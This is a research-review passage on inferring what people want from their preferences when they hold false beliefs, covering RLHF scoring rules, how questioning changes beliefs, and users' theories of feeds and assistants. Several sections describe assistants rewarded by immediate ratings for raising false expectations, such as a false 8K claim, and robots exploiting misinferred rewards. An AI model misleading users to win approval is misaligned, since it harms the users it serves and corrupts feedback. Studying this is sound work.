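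At the fork, a person's own choices reveal only the product (2q − 1)Δ. Suppose the observer instead shows the person one clip of a traveller who goes Left and arrives at A, and another of a traveller who goes Right and arrives at B. If the person judges each clip by where it ends, the log-odds of preferring the one that ends at A are Δ, whatever q is.

Beliefs can still affect the choice through what the person expects to happen after the clip ends. If A is a railway station, the person may want to arrive there only because they mistakenly expect a train. The observer therefore needs to know whether people count such expectations when they judge a clip.

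### Three rules for scoring a clip

Researchers usually assume that people give each clip a score, and that the log-odds of preferring one clip to another equal the difference in their scores. They have used three scoring rules.

| Rule | Score | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t,a_t) | Rewards during the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)] | How close each action came to the best one, given the person's beliefs |
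| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T) | Rewards during the clip, plus those the person expects afterwards |

The sums run over the steps of the clip. In cumulative advantage, Q and V are the person's believed values, assuming every later action is the best one. In bootstrapped return, V can be any estimate of the future, however wrong.

Partial return is the most common assumption, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train AI chatbots on people's preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes cumulative advantage with the sign reversed, which it calls "regret". *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues for bootstrapped return.

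Cumulative advantage brings back the original problem. At the fork, the advantage of Left over Right is (2q − 1)Δ, just as in the person's own choices. Someone who scores clips this way judges the traveller's decision, so a traveller who goes Left gets the same score whether they reach A or B.

### A false belief about the edge of a grid

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. To put numbers on their example, suppose the robot is in the second of ten cells in a row, the treasure is in the tenth, and every step has a reward of −1. In one clip the robot takes one step left, and in the other it takes two steps right. The step left has the higher partial return (−1 versus −2), although it takes the robot away from the treasure.

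Suppose the person wrongly believes that the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. They think the robot is one step from the treasure after moving left once, and four steps from it after moving right twice. Adding the steps in the clips gives totals of 2 and 6, so under bootstrapped return they prefer the step left by 4. Someone who knows that the row has ends would count 10 and 8, and prefer the steps right by 2.

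An observer who assumes cumulative advantage, and knows that the row does not wrap around, will misread the first person. That person thinks the best move from the leftmost cell is another step left, but this move leaves the robot against the wall. To explain the person's preference under the real dynamics, the observer has to infer a reward for pushing left there, and a robot that maximised this reward would push against the wall for ever.

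An observer who assumes bootstrapped return fits r and V jointly to the choices. The false belief then appears in V, as a high value for the leftmost cell, while r contains only the penalty for each step and the reward for the treasure. The observer discards V and plans with r under the real dynamics, so the robot walks to the right.

### Why the imagined future does not have to be true

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if two axioms hold. The first is that there is some reward function for which the person prefers whichever endless future, or gamble over endless futures, has the higher expected total reward.

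The second axiom connects clips to those futures. Under this axiom, the person imagines a continuation of each clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the first with its continuation to the second with its continuation. The imagined dynamics and actions can be completely wrong, but the effect of where the continuation starts must fade in the long run.

Under these axioms, there are functions r and V whose bootstrapped return reproduces all the person's preferences between clips. In every such pair, r also ranks endless futures as the person does. An observer who finds any such pair can therefore use r as the reward without knowing what the person imagined.

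The proof subtracts the average reward per step in the imagined future from each reward. A false belief can change that average, but the average is the same at every step, so subtracting it does not change which endless future is better. The rest of the false belief's effect is contained in V. Every clip that ends in a given state must use the same V for that state, however the clip got there, so the observer can't choose V freely and adjust r to match, as they could in the first section.

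Adding a constant to the reward matters in tasks that end. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 with every step and so hurries to its goal. If the observer adds 2 to every reward, the robot gains 1 with every step and avoids the goal. Under partial return, these two rewards can't be distinguished using comparisons between clips of equal length.

The theorem also assumes that people judge clips by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens when the person uses one rule and the observer assumes another. The table shows whether an observer recovers a reward that matches what the person wants, given unlimited comparisons and knowledge of the real dynamics where the method needs it.

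| Rule the person uses | Observer assumes partial return | Observer assumes cumulative advantage | Observer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if beliefs are true | Only if beliefs are true | Only if beliefs are true |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it does not help if people with false beliefs score clips by cumulative advantage.

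Assuming partial return when people use bootstrapped return can be very harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that if all clips last one step and both clips in each pair start in the same state, the observer recovers the value function V, plus a constant, instead of the reward r. The inferred reward then includes all the person's false beliefs about the future. With longer clips, the observer recovers a mixture of r and V.

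Even a small share of V in the inferred reward can be disastrous. In their example, a robot must pass through an unpleasant state, with a reward of −1, to reach a very good one, and then usually has to wait a long time before trying again. If the inferred reward gives the unpleasant state even a little credit for what it leads to, the robot may maximize that reward by staying there forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

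### Two simulated people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid and stay there. Both expected the robot to get closer to the corner with probability 0.9 at each step. One knew the robot could not pass through the walls, while the other thought the grid wrapped around and so valued all four corners highly.

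Each clip showed three random moves from a random cell, and the simulated people chose between clips by bootstrapped return with the usual noise. To make the problem harder, the researchers left out pairs of clips that ended in the same state. They recovered the same reward from both simulated people, but needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten seconds per comparison, that would take a real person nearly 42 hours.

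Multiplying one person's V by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. When two clips end in equally valuable states, a difference of 1 in the rewards along the way raises the chance of choosing the better clip from 50% to 73%. When the better clip's end state is also worth 8 more, the same difference raises the chance only from 99.97% to 99.99%, which is very hard to measure.

Observers need far fewer comparisons if they restrict the form of the reward. Knox and colleagues described the reward in a 10×10 grid as a weighted sum of a few features, such as coins and road surfaces. In their tests with people, sets of about 180 comparisons were always enough to infer a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour. But these people had learned the grid's real dynamics, so the tests did not involve false beliefs.

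### Clips that end in the same state

When both clips end in the same state, V(s_T) cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. In the simulation, using such pairs sped up learning, especially when V was large.

The observer could show the driver who avoids the bridge two trips that reach the office at nine, one over the bridge and one through a tunnel. A driver who clearly prefers the tunnel trip probably dislikes something about the bridge itself. If they have no preference, they probably avoid the bridge on ordinary mornings because of what they believe about the traffic. The endings must match in everything that affects the driver's future, including the time of arrival and the state of the car. This isn't always possible, since a trip that ends in a crash can't end in the same state as one that doesn't.

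If the clips also start in the same state, the observer may not need to know which rule people use. When every move in a clip goes exactly as the viewer expected, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and cumulative advantage equals Σ r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T) − V(s₀). If two clips share a start and end, their V terms cancel in the comparison and all three rules agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes this agreement for full trajectories with deterministic moves.

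### Why starting states must vary

However, if both clips in every pair start in the same state, choices between them can't distinguish some reward functions. Suppose moves are deterministic, and let Φ assign any number to each state. Add Φ(s) − Φ(s') to the reward for each move from s to s', which is potential shaping again, without discounting, and add Φ to V. Over a clip, the changes to the reward sum to Φ(s₀) − Φ(s_T) and the change to V adds Φ(s_T), so the score changes by Φ(s₀). This change is the same for two clips that start in the same state, so it cancels when they are compared.

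For example, one person at the fork doesn't care about the journey but expects something worth 2 to happen at A. Another expects no such event, but gets a reward of 2 for arriving at A and loses 2 on leaving it. Both assign a value of 2 to every clip from the fork to A, and 0 to every clip from the fork to anywhere else.

The observer can tell the two people apart by showing a clip that starts at A and stays there. The person who expects something at A values this clip at 2, the same as a clip of someone arriving from the fork. The person who enjoys arriving values it at 0 and prefers the arrival clip by 2.

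As with other potential shaping, this matters only if the roads change. An observer who recorded the pleasure of arriving at A as a reward for turning Left would keep turning Left after roadworks rerouted that road to B. Requiring the reward to depend only on places, as the simulation did, usually removes the problem.

### How real people judge clips

The simulated people chose by exactly the rule the observer assumed, so the simulation can't show how real people judge clips. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched clips of a delivery van in the 10×10 grid. Cumulative advantage predicted these preferences better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. When the difference in partial return was held fixed, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

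This is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but it doesn't show whether they judge decisions or outcomes. The van's moves were deterministic and people had learned how it moved, so cumulative advantage equaled bootstrapped return minus V(s₀). A study that gave people a false belief about the moves, or made the moves random, could distinguish the two rules.

If people judge a clip by how much the situation improves, they also subtract the value of the starting state, V(s₀). The Φ(s₀) terms that shaping introduces then cancel in the score, so even clips with different starting states don't resolve the ambiguity. Knox and colleagues combined the start and end values into a single measure of improvement, so their analysis doesn't show the separate effect of the start value.

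Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, changed people's beliefs directly by showing them a self-driving car either driving well or crashing. They then asked these people to compare clips of faster and more cautious driving. Among the 138 people analysed, those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Bootstrapped return can account for this, because V can include the viewer's doubts about how the car will drive after the clip. The usual form of cumulative advantage can't, because it assumes that every later action will be the best. Dandekar and colleagues therefore propose a version based on how well the viewer expects the car to drive.

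Researchers can also try to change the rule people use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to score clips by either partial return or regret. Both kinds of training made people follow the rule they were taught more closely in the game they had trained on, but only training in partial return carried over to a new game. Partial return ignores what happens after the clip, so this training could be another way to keep false beliefs about the future out of people's preferences. However, rewards learned from the preferences of people trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly. The researchers left bootstrapped return for future work, and both clips in each of their pairs started in the same state.

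The wording of the question may also matter. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which shows better behavior?", which seems to invite people to judge decisions. An observer who wants to keep a person's false beliefs from affecting the answer should probably ask which events the person would rather have happen. In the Hatgis-Kessell experiments, changing the question shifted people's answers significantly only in some settings.

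Viewers may also misread a clip or respond to something the researchers left out of the reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return in some pairs, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They may not have seen that the clumsy movement worked better, or they may have wanted graceful movement. If viewers can't see everything that matters, a robot may learn behaviour that looks good in the clips but does badly in ways they can't see, a problem that Marklund and Van Roy leave open.

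### Rating an assistant after the outcome

With AI assistants, the user's false belief may come from the assistant. If an assistant tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper may rate the assistant highly, buy the television and then find that the claim was false. Training on immediate ratings rewards the assistant for raising the shopper's expectations, whether or not they are accurate. Asking for the rating after the shopper has seen the outcome avoids this, because the shopper no longer has to predict how the purchase will turn out.

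In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used simulated outcomes for this purpose. A language model played a shopper, decided what to buy, simulated the result and then chose which of two assistants had given better service. The simulation may contain mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the shopper. For comparison, they trained another assistant on judgements the language model made before seeing any outcome.

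They then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. Participants rated the assistant on a five-point scale after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. The researchers scored each decision as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

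| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate judgements | Assistant trained on judgements after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they saw the outcomes. The study is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward false expectations, but it did not test whether an observer can infer what people want, because the researchers assigned the requirements.

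Real outcomes are harder to collect. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer, then to rate it again after a related event such as a booking confirmation. In two weeks, eight people had 182 conversations and re-rated 71 of them. Their trust in the answers changed, mostly downwards (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because only eight people took part and they rated six qualities of each answer, not just trust.

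It can also be hard to know how much of the future to show. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), models judged 2,849 actions by AI agents after seeing varying amounts of what followed. In a mug-heating task, the score for opening the microwave was 0.18 when the judge saw just the immediate result. It rose to 0.66 once the judge saw the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 with the full record. With longer clips, however, the observer may not be able to tell which part of a clip made someone prefer it.

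For decisions that take years to play out, simulation may be the only practical choice, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations than theirs. How accurate the simulation must be depends on how the observer uses the answers. To learn how much a driver dislikes jams, the observer can show films of a clear bridge and a jammed one without knowing which is more likely. But if the observer uses the driver's rating to score the advice that led to the bridge, the assistant will learn to advise against crossing it if the simulator shows too many jams.

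## How calibrating or questioning people changes them

Calibration tasks and questions can change the beliefs they are meant to measure. Someone who plays fifty rounds of a calibration game may learn how the controls work, and a driver asked how jammed the bridge will be may think about it properly for the first time. Psychologists call this measurement reactivity. The observer needs to know the belief behind the person's choices in the target task, and the measured belief may differ from it.

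People may learn from the outcomes they see during calibration, or think harder because someone questioned them. They may also choose actions that match their answers, get tired, or start acting to earn the payment.

### Learning during calibration

Suppose a person prefers A by 2 and at first believes that Left leads to A with probability 0.65. The observer puts a prize worth 1 at A and records a series of trips. The person sees where each trip ends, and their belief rises steadily to 0.8. With a choice noise of 1, their log-odds of going Left for the prize rise from 0.3 to 0.6. A single belief fitted to all these trips would be about 0.725.

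The observer also has a record of trips the person made for their own purposes. The log-odds of Left are 0.6 if the person made those trips before calibration and 1.2 if they made them afterwards.

| Calibration trips used | Fitted q | Inferred Δ, target recorded before | Inferred Δ, target recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first few | 0.65 | 2 | 4 |
| All of them | 0.725 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| The last few | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |

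Using all the calibration trips gives the wrong answer whether the target record was made before or after calibration. If the target record comes afterwards, the observer can let the person practise until their choices settle, and then keep recording for as long as necessary. A record made before calibration is much harder to interpret, because only the first few calibration trips reflect the belief the person held then. Even if the person could make 100 trips without learning anything, two standard errors either side of log-odds of 0.3 would run from −0.1 to 0.7, which allows any q from 0.45 to 0.85.

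Asking people for predictions may speed up their learning. St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn (2023) combined results from experiments in which students answered test questions before studying the material. The students later did 0.54 standard deviations better on those questions, but only 0.04 better on material the questions had not covered. These were ordinary test questions, so the effect may be different for predictions about where a road leads or a ball lands. If it is similar, asking someone where Left leads just before they find out would make the belief the observer is trying to measure change faster.

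### Thinking harder because someone asked

Economists often ask players what they expect their opponents to do, and use the answers to explain the players' choices. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) tested whether asking changes how people play. Pairs of students played the same game for 36 rounds. One player won $3.80 if they chose Up and their opponent chose Left, 20 cents if they chose Down and their opponent chose Right, and nothing otherwise. The opponent won 20 cents in the other two cases.

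In one group, 40 pairs only played. In another, players in 46 pairs also guessed their partner's next move but were not paid for their guesses. In the third, players in 46 pairs stated a probability for that move each round and earned up to 10 cents for accuracy.

Among the players who could win $3.80, those who were paid to state probabilities played significantly differently from those who simply played, but those who only guessed did not. The partners, whose possible winnings were small and equal, showed no effect. Rutström and Wilcox then used a learning model to infer what the players with the $3.80 prize had believed before the first round.

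| Group | Inferred belief that the partner will start with Left | Partners who did |
|---|---|---|
| Simply played | 89% | 40% |
| Guessed without payment | 62% | 22% |
| Stated probabilities for payment | 45% | 35% |

They estimate that players who simply played needed perhaps twenty rounds to become as accurate as the paid group was at the start. An observer who used the 45% from the questioned players to explain the others' first moves would conclude, by a rough calculation, that the others valued the $3.80 at about twice its worth.

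The 89% is uncertain, though. Its standard error is 29 percentage points, and it is inferred from choices, so it may reflect players' rewards as well as their beliefs. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the large prize has an emotional pull that weakens when players have to think about their partner. If so, the questions may have changed how strongly the prize attracted players as well as what they believed. Choice noise also seems to have changed, since the paid group's choices followed expected winnings over 50% more closely.

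Experiments with public goods games have found opposite effects of asking players to predict each other's contributions. Players choose how much money to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally. Each player does best by keeping their money, but the group does best if everyone contributes. Rachel Croson reported in 2000 that players who predicted the others' contributions gave less than players who did not, although the difference was no longer significant by the end. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, did not find this difference in a similar experiment and could not fully explain why. Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found that players paid for accurate predictions tended to contribute more than players who made unpaid predictions or none, and the gap grew over ten rounds.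 An observer who inferred generosity from contributions would therefore underestimate it in Croson's predictors and overestimate it in Gächter and Renner's paid predictors.

Perhaps the questions only speed up learning that would happen anyway. That would fit the results of Croson and of Rutström and Wilcox, where experience reduced the difference, but not those of Gächter and Renner. Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that questions change play when a player's immediate inclination conflicts with what they would choose on reflection. They proposed this after seeing the results of only three games. The conjecture would also explain why Nyarko and Schotter found no effect in a game without such a conflict. If it is right, a question could easily change the behavior of a driver who avoids the bridge out of habit.

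### Keeping to an answer

Asking people about their future behaviour can change what they do, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the proportion who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Across 116 tests, the average effect was much smaller, at 0.24 standard deviations.

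The effect may be smaller still. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised studies with about 104,000 people and found an effect of 0.06, along with signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. In the six preregistered studies, the effect was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. In a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) had already judged the case for using the effect in public health to be limited.

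The registered studies are the better evidence, but they may underestimate the effect of a questionnaire on people who answer it. About two-thirds of their participants came from a single trial that sent questionnaires with letters about cancer screening. As Wood and colleagues explain, field studies often count everyone who receives a questionnaire, including people who never fill it in.

An effect of 0.24 raises log-odds by about 0.44 under a standard conversion. If a question raised someone's log-odds of going Left from 1.2 to 1.64, and they correctly reported q = 0.8, the observer would infer Δ = 2.7 instead of 2. With an effect of 0.06, the observer would infer Δ = 2.2.

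In most of these studies, though, people said what they would do. Someone who says where Left leads makes no such commitment. It is also unclear whether a wish to be consistent causes the effect. Wood and colleagues found little support for this explanation or its main rivals, but their test was indirect. They rated how uncomfortable people would probably feel about acting against their answers, and did not measure anyone's actual discomfort.

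If people do act to match their answers, comparing their reports with their choices when the reward is known can fail to show that a report differs from the belief they usually act on. Suppose someone usually acts on q = 0.4 but says 0.8 when asked, and then acts on 0.8 to avoid contradicting themselves. Their choices now match their report, but an observer who uses that report to interpret their earlier trips will get the sign of their preference wrong. *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design* (Hua, 2025) describes a registered experiment that varies the timing and content of belief questions to test whether asking them makes people more generous or more honest.

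### Payment and fatigue

Paying people for both their choices and their predictions lets them use a prediction to insure against a choice turning out badly. Suppose someone at the fork gets $8 for reaching A and another $8 for correctly predicting where they will end up. If they believe q = 0.8, going Left and predicting A gives them an 80% chance of $16, while going Left and predicting B guarantees them $8. A cautious person may predict B for the guaranteed $8, and an observer who took that prediction as their real belief would wrongly conclude that they went Left to reach B.

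Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested how often people hedge by stating predictions that offset the risk in their choices. In a game where the opportunity to hedge was easy to see, 32.5% of choices and predictions fitted this pattern when players earned money for both, compared with 15.4% when they earned money for only one. In another game, where the opportunity was harder to see, the payment scheme made no significant difference. Paying for only one of the two, picked at random, removes the opportunity to hedge but halves the average reward for each.

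Fatigue probably makes choices noisier. If λ rises from 1 during calibration to 1.5 in the target task, log-odds of 1.2 fall to 0.8, and an observer who still assumes λ = 1 infers Δ = 1.33 instead of 2. A break would help, unless people forget what they have learned.

### What the precautions cost

Hiding outcomes is the most direct way to stop people from learning. If the screen goes dark after each turn at the fork and the observer pays all the prizes at the end, the person can make hundreds of choices without revising their belief of 0.65. In a task with many steps, however, the person needs to see the result of one action to choose the next. To hide outcomes, the observer would have to show unconnected situations and ask for one action in each, which would not suit someone who steers by constant correction.

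Telling people only whether they succeeded keeps them more motivated. Smith and colleagues did this in their pendulum experiment and found no evidence of learning, probably because people who missed did not find out where the ball had gone. The method would fail at the fork, because anyone who learns whether they won the prize at A also learns where the road led.

Varying the order of tasks can reveal reactivity but does not always correct for it. Smith and colleagues randomised the order of catching and releasing, but every student drew the paths last, after 480 rounds of the other tasks. Tiredness could have made the drawings worse, although earlier studies without those rounds found similar mistakes.

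At the fork, suppose everyone prefers A by 2, and half of a group does the target task before calibration while the other half does it afterwards. An observer who uses the last calibration trips infers a preference of 1 for the first half and 2 for the second. The difference reveals the problem, but the average, 1.5, is still wrong. Fitting one belief to all the calibration trips gives 1.33 and 2.67, whose average is correct only because the belief rose steadily. If people learned most in the first few trips, the average would be too low.

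A control group that never answers questions or does calibration tasks shows whether measurement changes behaviour on average, but detecting a change can require large groups. If calibration raises the proportion who go Left from 65% to 77%, the observer needs about 210 people in each group, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An effect as small as the one Miles and colleagues found would require more than 7,000. Even a clear difference would not show whether beliefs, preferences or noise had changed.

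Asking people about their beliefs after they choose keeps the questions from affecting their choices, but by then they may have learned from the outcomes. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker avoided this by giving no results until the end, and found no significant difference in choices between people who played all 14 games first and people who stated their beliefs first. Beliefs stated after choosing may still be rationalisations. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that people may partly infer their beliefs from their own inclinations. Someone who turns left out of habit might then say that turning left leads where they want to go.

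The observer can also let the belief change over time in the model. A simple rule treats the starting belief q₁ as worth k trips of experience:

belief after t trips = (kq₁ + m) / (k + t),

where m is the number of trips on which Left led to A or Right led to B. If q₁ = 0.65, k = 20 and 27 of 30 trips fit that pattern, the belief rises to (13 + 27)/50 = 0.8. The observer can then use 0.65 to interpret an earlier target record and 0.8 to interpret a later one. Rutström and Wilcox used a more elaborate rule in which each round counts for 5 to 10% less with every round that passes. The beliefs they inferred this way predicted the choices of players with the $3.80 prize better than those players' own stated probabilities did.

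The observer has to assume the right learning rule and estimate q₁ and k, and one person's early choices contain little information about either. A person who goes Left for the prize more often over time could also be choosing more carefully, so the observer needs a separate measure of the noise in their choices.

### When the change does no harm

An observer who only wants to learn the person's reward can tolerate a changed belief, as long as they measure the belief after it changes and then record the target choices. In the example, someone whose belief has settled at 0.8 still prefers A by 2. An assistant can plan with that preference and the real dynamics without knowing that the person once believed 0.65. Reddy and colleagues assume that the belief is fixed, which is most plausible once it has settled. Changes in belief are also harmless if they concern only outcomes that the person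 values equally. None of this helps if the measurement has changed what the person wants.

The harm is greatest when the observer applies the results to people who never took part. A navigation company might calibrate 100 volunteers and use their final belief to interpret the trips of a million other drivers. If the volunteers have learned that q is 0.8 while the other drivers still believe it is 0.65, the company will infer that the other drivers' preference for A is half as strong as it really is.

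## Users' theories of recommender systems and AI assistants

A recommender system is the program that chooses what appears in a video or music feed. It infers people's preferences from what they watch, skip and like, and its designers usually treat each reaction as a judgment of a single item. But a like also changes what the feed shows next, and someone who knows this may press the button to change the feed. They have to guess what effect it will have, and that guess is a dynamics belief. The platform, like the observer at the fork, therefore has to separate what people want from what they believe their actions will do.

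Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* that pressing "like" may not affect how much a person enjoys the song that is playing. If it doesn't, and they don't press it out of habit or to express themselves, their only reason to press it is the effect they expect it to have on later recommendations. Suppose they expect a like to add n similar songs to their next ten, each worth Δ more to them than the song it replaces. Their log-odds of pressing are then nΔ. A listener with n = 1 and Δ = 2 presses as often as one with n = 4 and Δ = 0.5, who values each replacement a quarter as much but expects four times as many.

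### Skipping a video to keep it out of the feed

Cen and colleagues describe someone who would enjoy a cat video but expects that watching it will fill their feed with cats. Suppose watching the video is worth 1 to them, skipping it is worth 0, and an average video from their usual feed is worth 1.5. They believe that one view will replace four later videos with cat videos, which would reduce the value of their feed by 4 × (1.5 − 1) = 2. Their log-odds of watching are 1 − 2 = −1, so they skip the video 73% of the time.

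A naive learner assumes that people react only to the video in front of them. It takes the log-odds as the video's value and concludes that this person dislikes cat videos. If the learner knew the believed number of extra cat videos, n, and the value of the usual feed, it could solve

log-odds of watching = u − n(1.5 − u)

for the value of the cat video, u. With log-odds of −1, the answers are:

| Believed extra cat videos after one view | Inferred value of a cat video |
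|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.25 |

If this person believes that a view adds even one extra cat video, their apparent dislike of cat videos is actually a liking. If a view really adds only 0.2 cat videos on average and the person knew this, they would watch 71% of the time. They may never find out, because the platform responds to their skips by showing fewer cat videos, which seems to confirm that skipping was wise.

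Unlike the fork, which stays the same whatever the observer concludes, a feed changes when the platform updates its estimates. Cen and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare algorithms. If people press "like" more often under a new algorithm, they may prefer its suggestions, or they may find them worse and be trying harder to change them.

### Folk theories of the feed

Researchers call people's informal explanations of how such systems work folk theories. *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman et al., 2015) found that users were often unaware that an algorithm selected what they saw. According to Joho the Blog's live notes on a 2017 talk by Karrie Karahalios, a coauthor of the paper, 38% knew this in 2012, though the blogger warns that the notes are rough. For people who don't know that their clicks have consequences, n is zero and the naive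 learner's model of them is correct.

*First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative versions of their feeds. One interface had visible "seams", or hints about what the algorithm was doing. The interviews turned up ten folk theories, some of them unexpected. According to the notes on Karahalios's talk, one was the "personal engagement theory" that liking and clicking on things brings more of them.

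French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, then used two more samples of about 1,500 each to group the metaphors into broader theories. Interviews and metaphors show which ideas are common, but a learner needs a number to correct for the cat-video problem, because two people who both hold the personal engagement theory may have n = 1 and n = 9.

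### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues tested whether beliefs about an algorithm change what people do. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random from a fixed set, whatever the listener did, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

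At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told a third group nothing about the algorithm and only asked them to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

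People who had heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who had heard about listening time rated 6.4. Compared with receiving no information, hearing about likes increased the number of songs rated by 2.9, and hearing about listening time reduced it by 3.0. Expecting personal recommendations increased the number of ratings by 3.6 and fast skips by 3.0, and people who expected them also spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster.

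Participants may have taken the descriptions as requests, which would explain why people rated more songs after hearing about ratings. This explains less well why people who heard only about listening time rated fewer songs, or why people who expected recommendations clicked more on the player's other controls, which no one had mentioned. If participants were acting strategically, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected it to choose songs for them, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. They suggest that participants brought shared assumptions from other platforms, such as that likes count for more than listening time.

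In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described clearly strategic behaviour on platforms they normally use. This figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked, to keep similar ones from filling their feed. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts.

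The experiment shows that people offered the same songs behave differently when their beliefs about the algorithm differ. Cen and colleagues did not fit their model of users to the data, so they did not estimate what any participant believed or which songs that participant really liked.

### What people believe about assistants

How people use an AI assistant depends on what they think it can do. Someone who rarely asks it for help may have little need for help, or may doubt that its answers would be good.

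Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people's beliefs about a language model's ability carry over from one question to another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic. For most randomly paired questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change them.

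The changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, the best program identified the pair that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a program that used only whether the model had answered correctly. On randomly chosen pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models by how well the models' performance matched people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 came first for users who would rely on an answer at 50% confidence, but last for those who required 99%. They conclude that capable models can cause false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for GPT-4's drop in rank is thin, because the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models are now several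 generations old, and people may have since learned more about what assistants can do.

Other studies suggest that people rely on a few simple assumptions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people tended to expect an AI to make the same choices they would. They projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly, but predicted other people's average choices much more accurately. Someone who assumes that an assistant shares their tastes may not bother to state them, and an observer could mistake their silence for a lack of preference.

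Stated beliefs about assistants may also fail to predict behaviour, as they did with falling balls. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), whether an AI tool made its errors on easy or hard tasks affected how well people expected it to perform, but did not significantly affect how much they relied on it. The researchers measured reliance through bids for the tool and think this method may partly explain the result.

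### Memory and ratings

People also disagree about what an assistant remembers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about systems that save details from past conversations and retrieve them later. Some thought memory lasted only for one conversation, and others thought the company trained the model on what they said. A third group imagined the assistant summarising and selecting what to keep, which is closer to how these systems work. Many said they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

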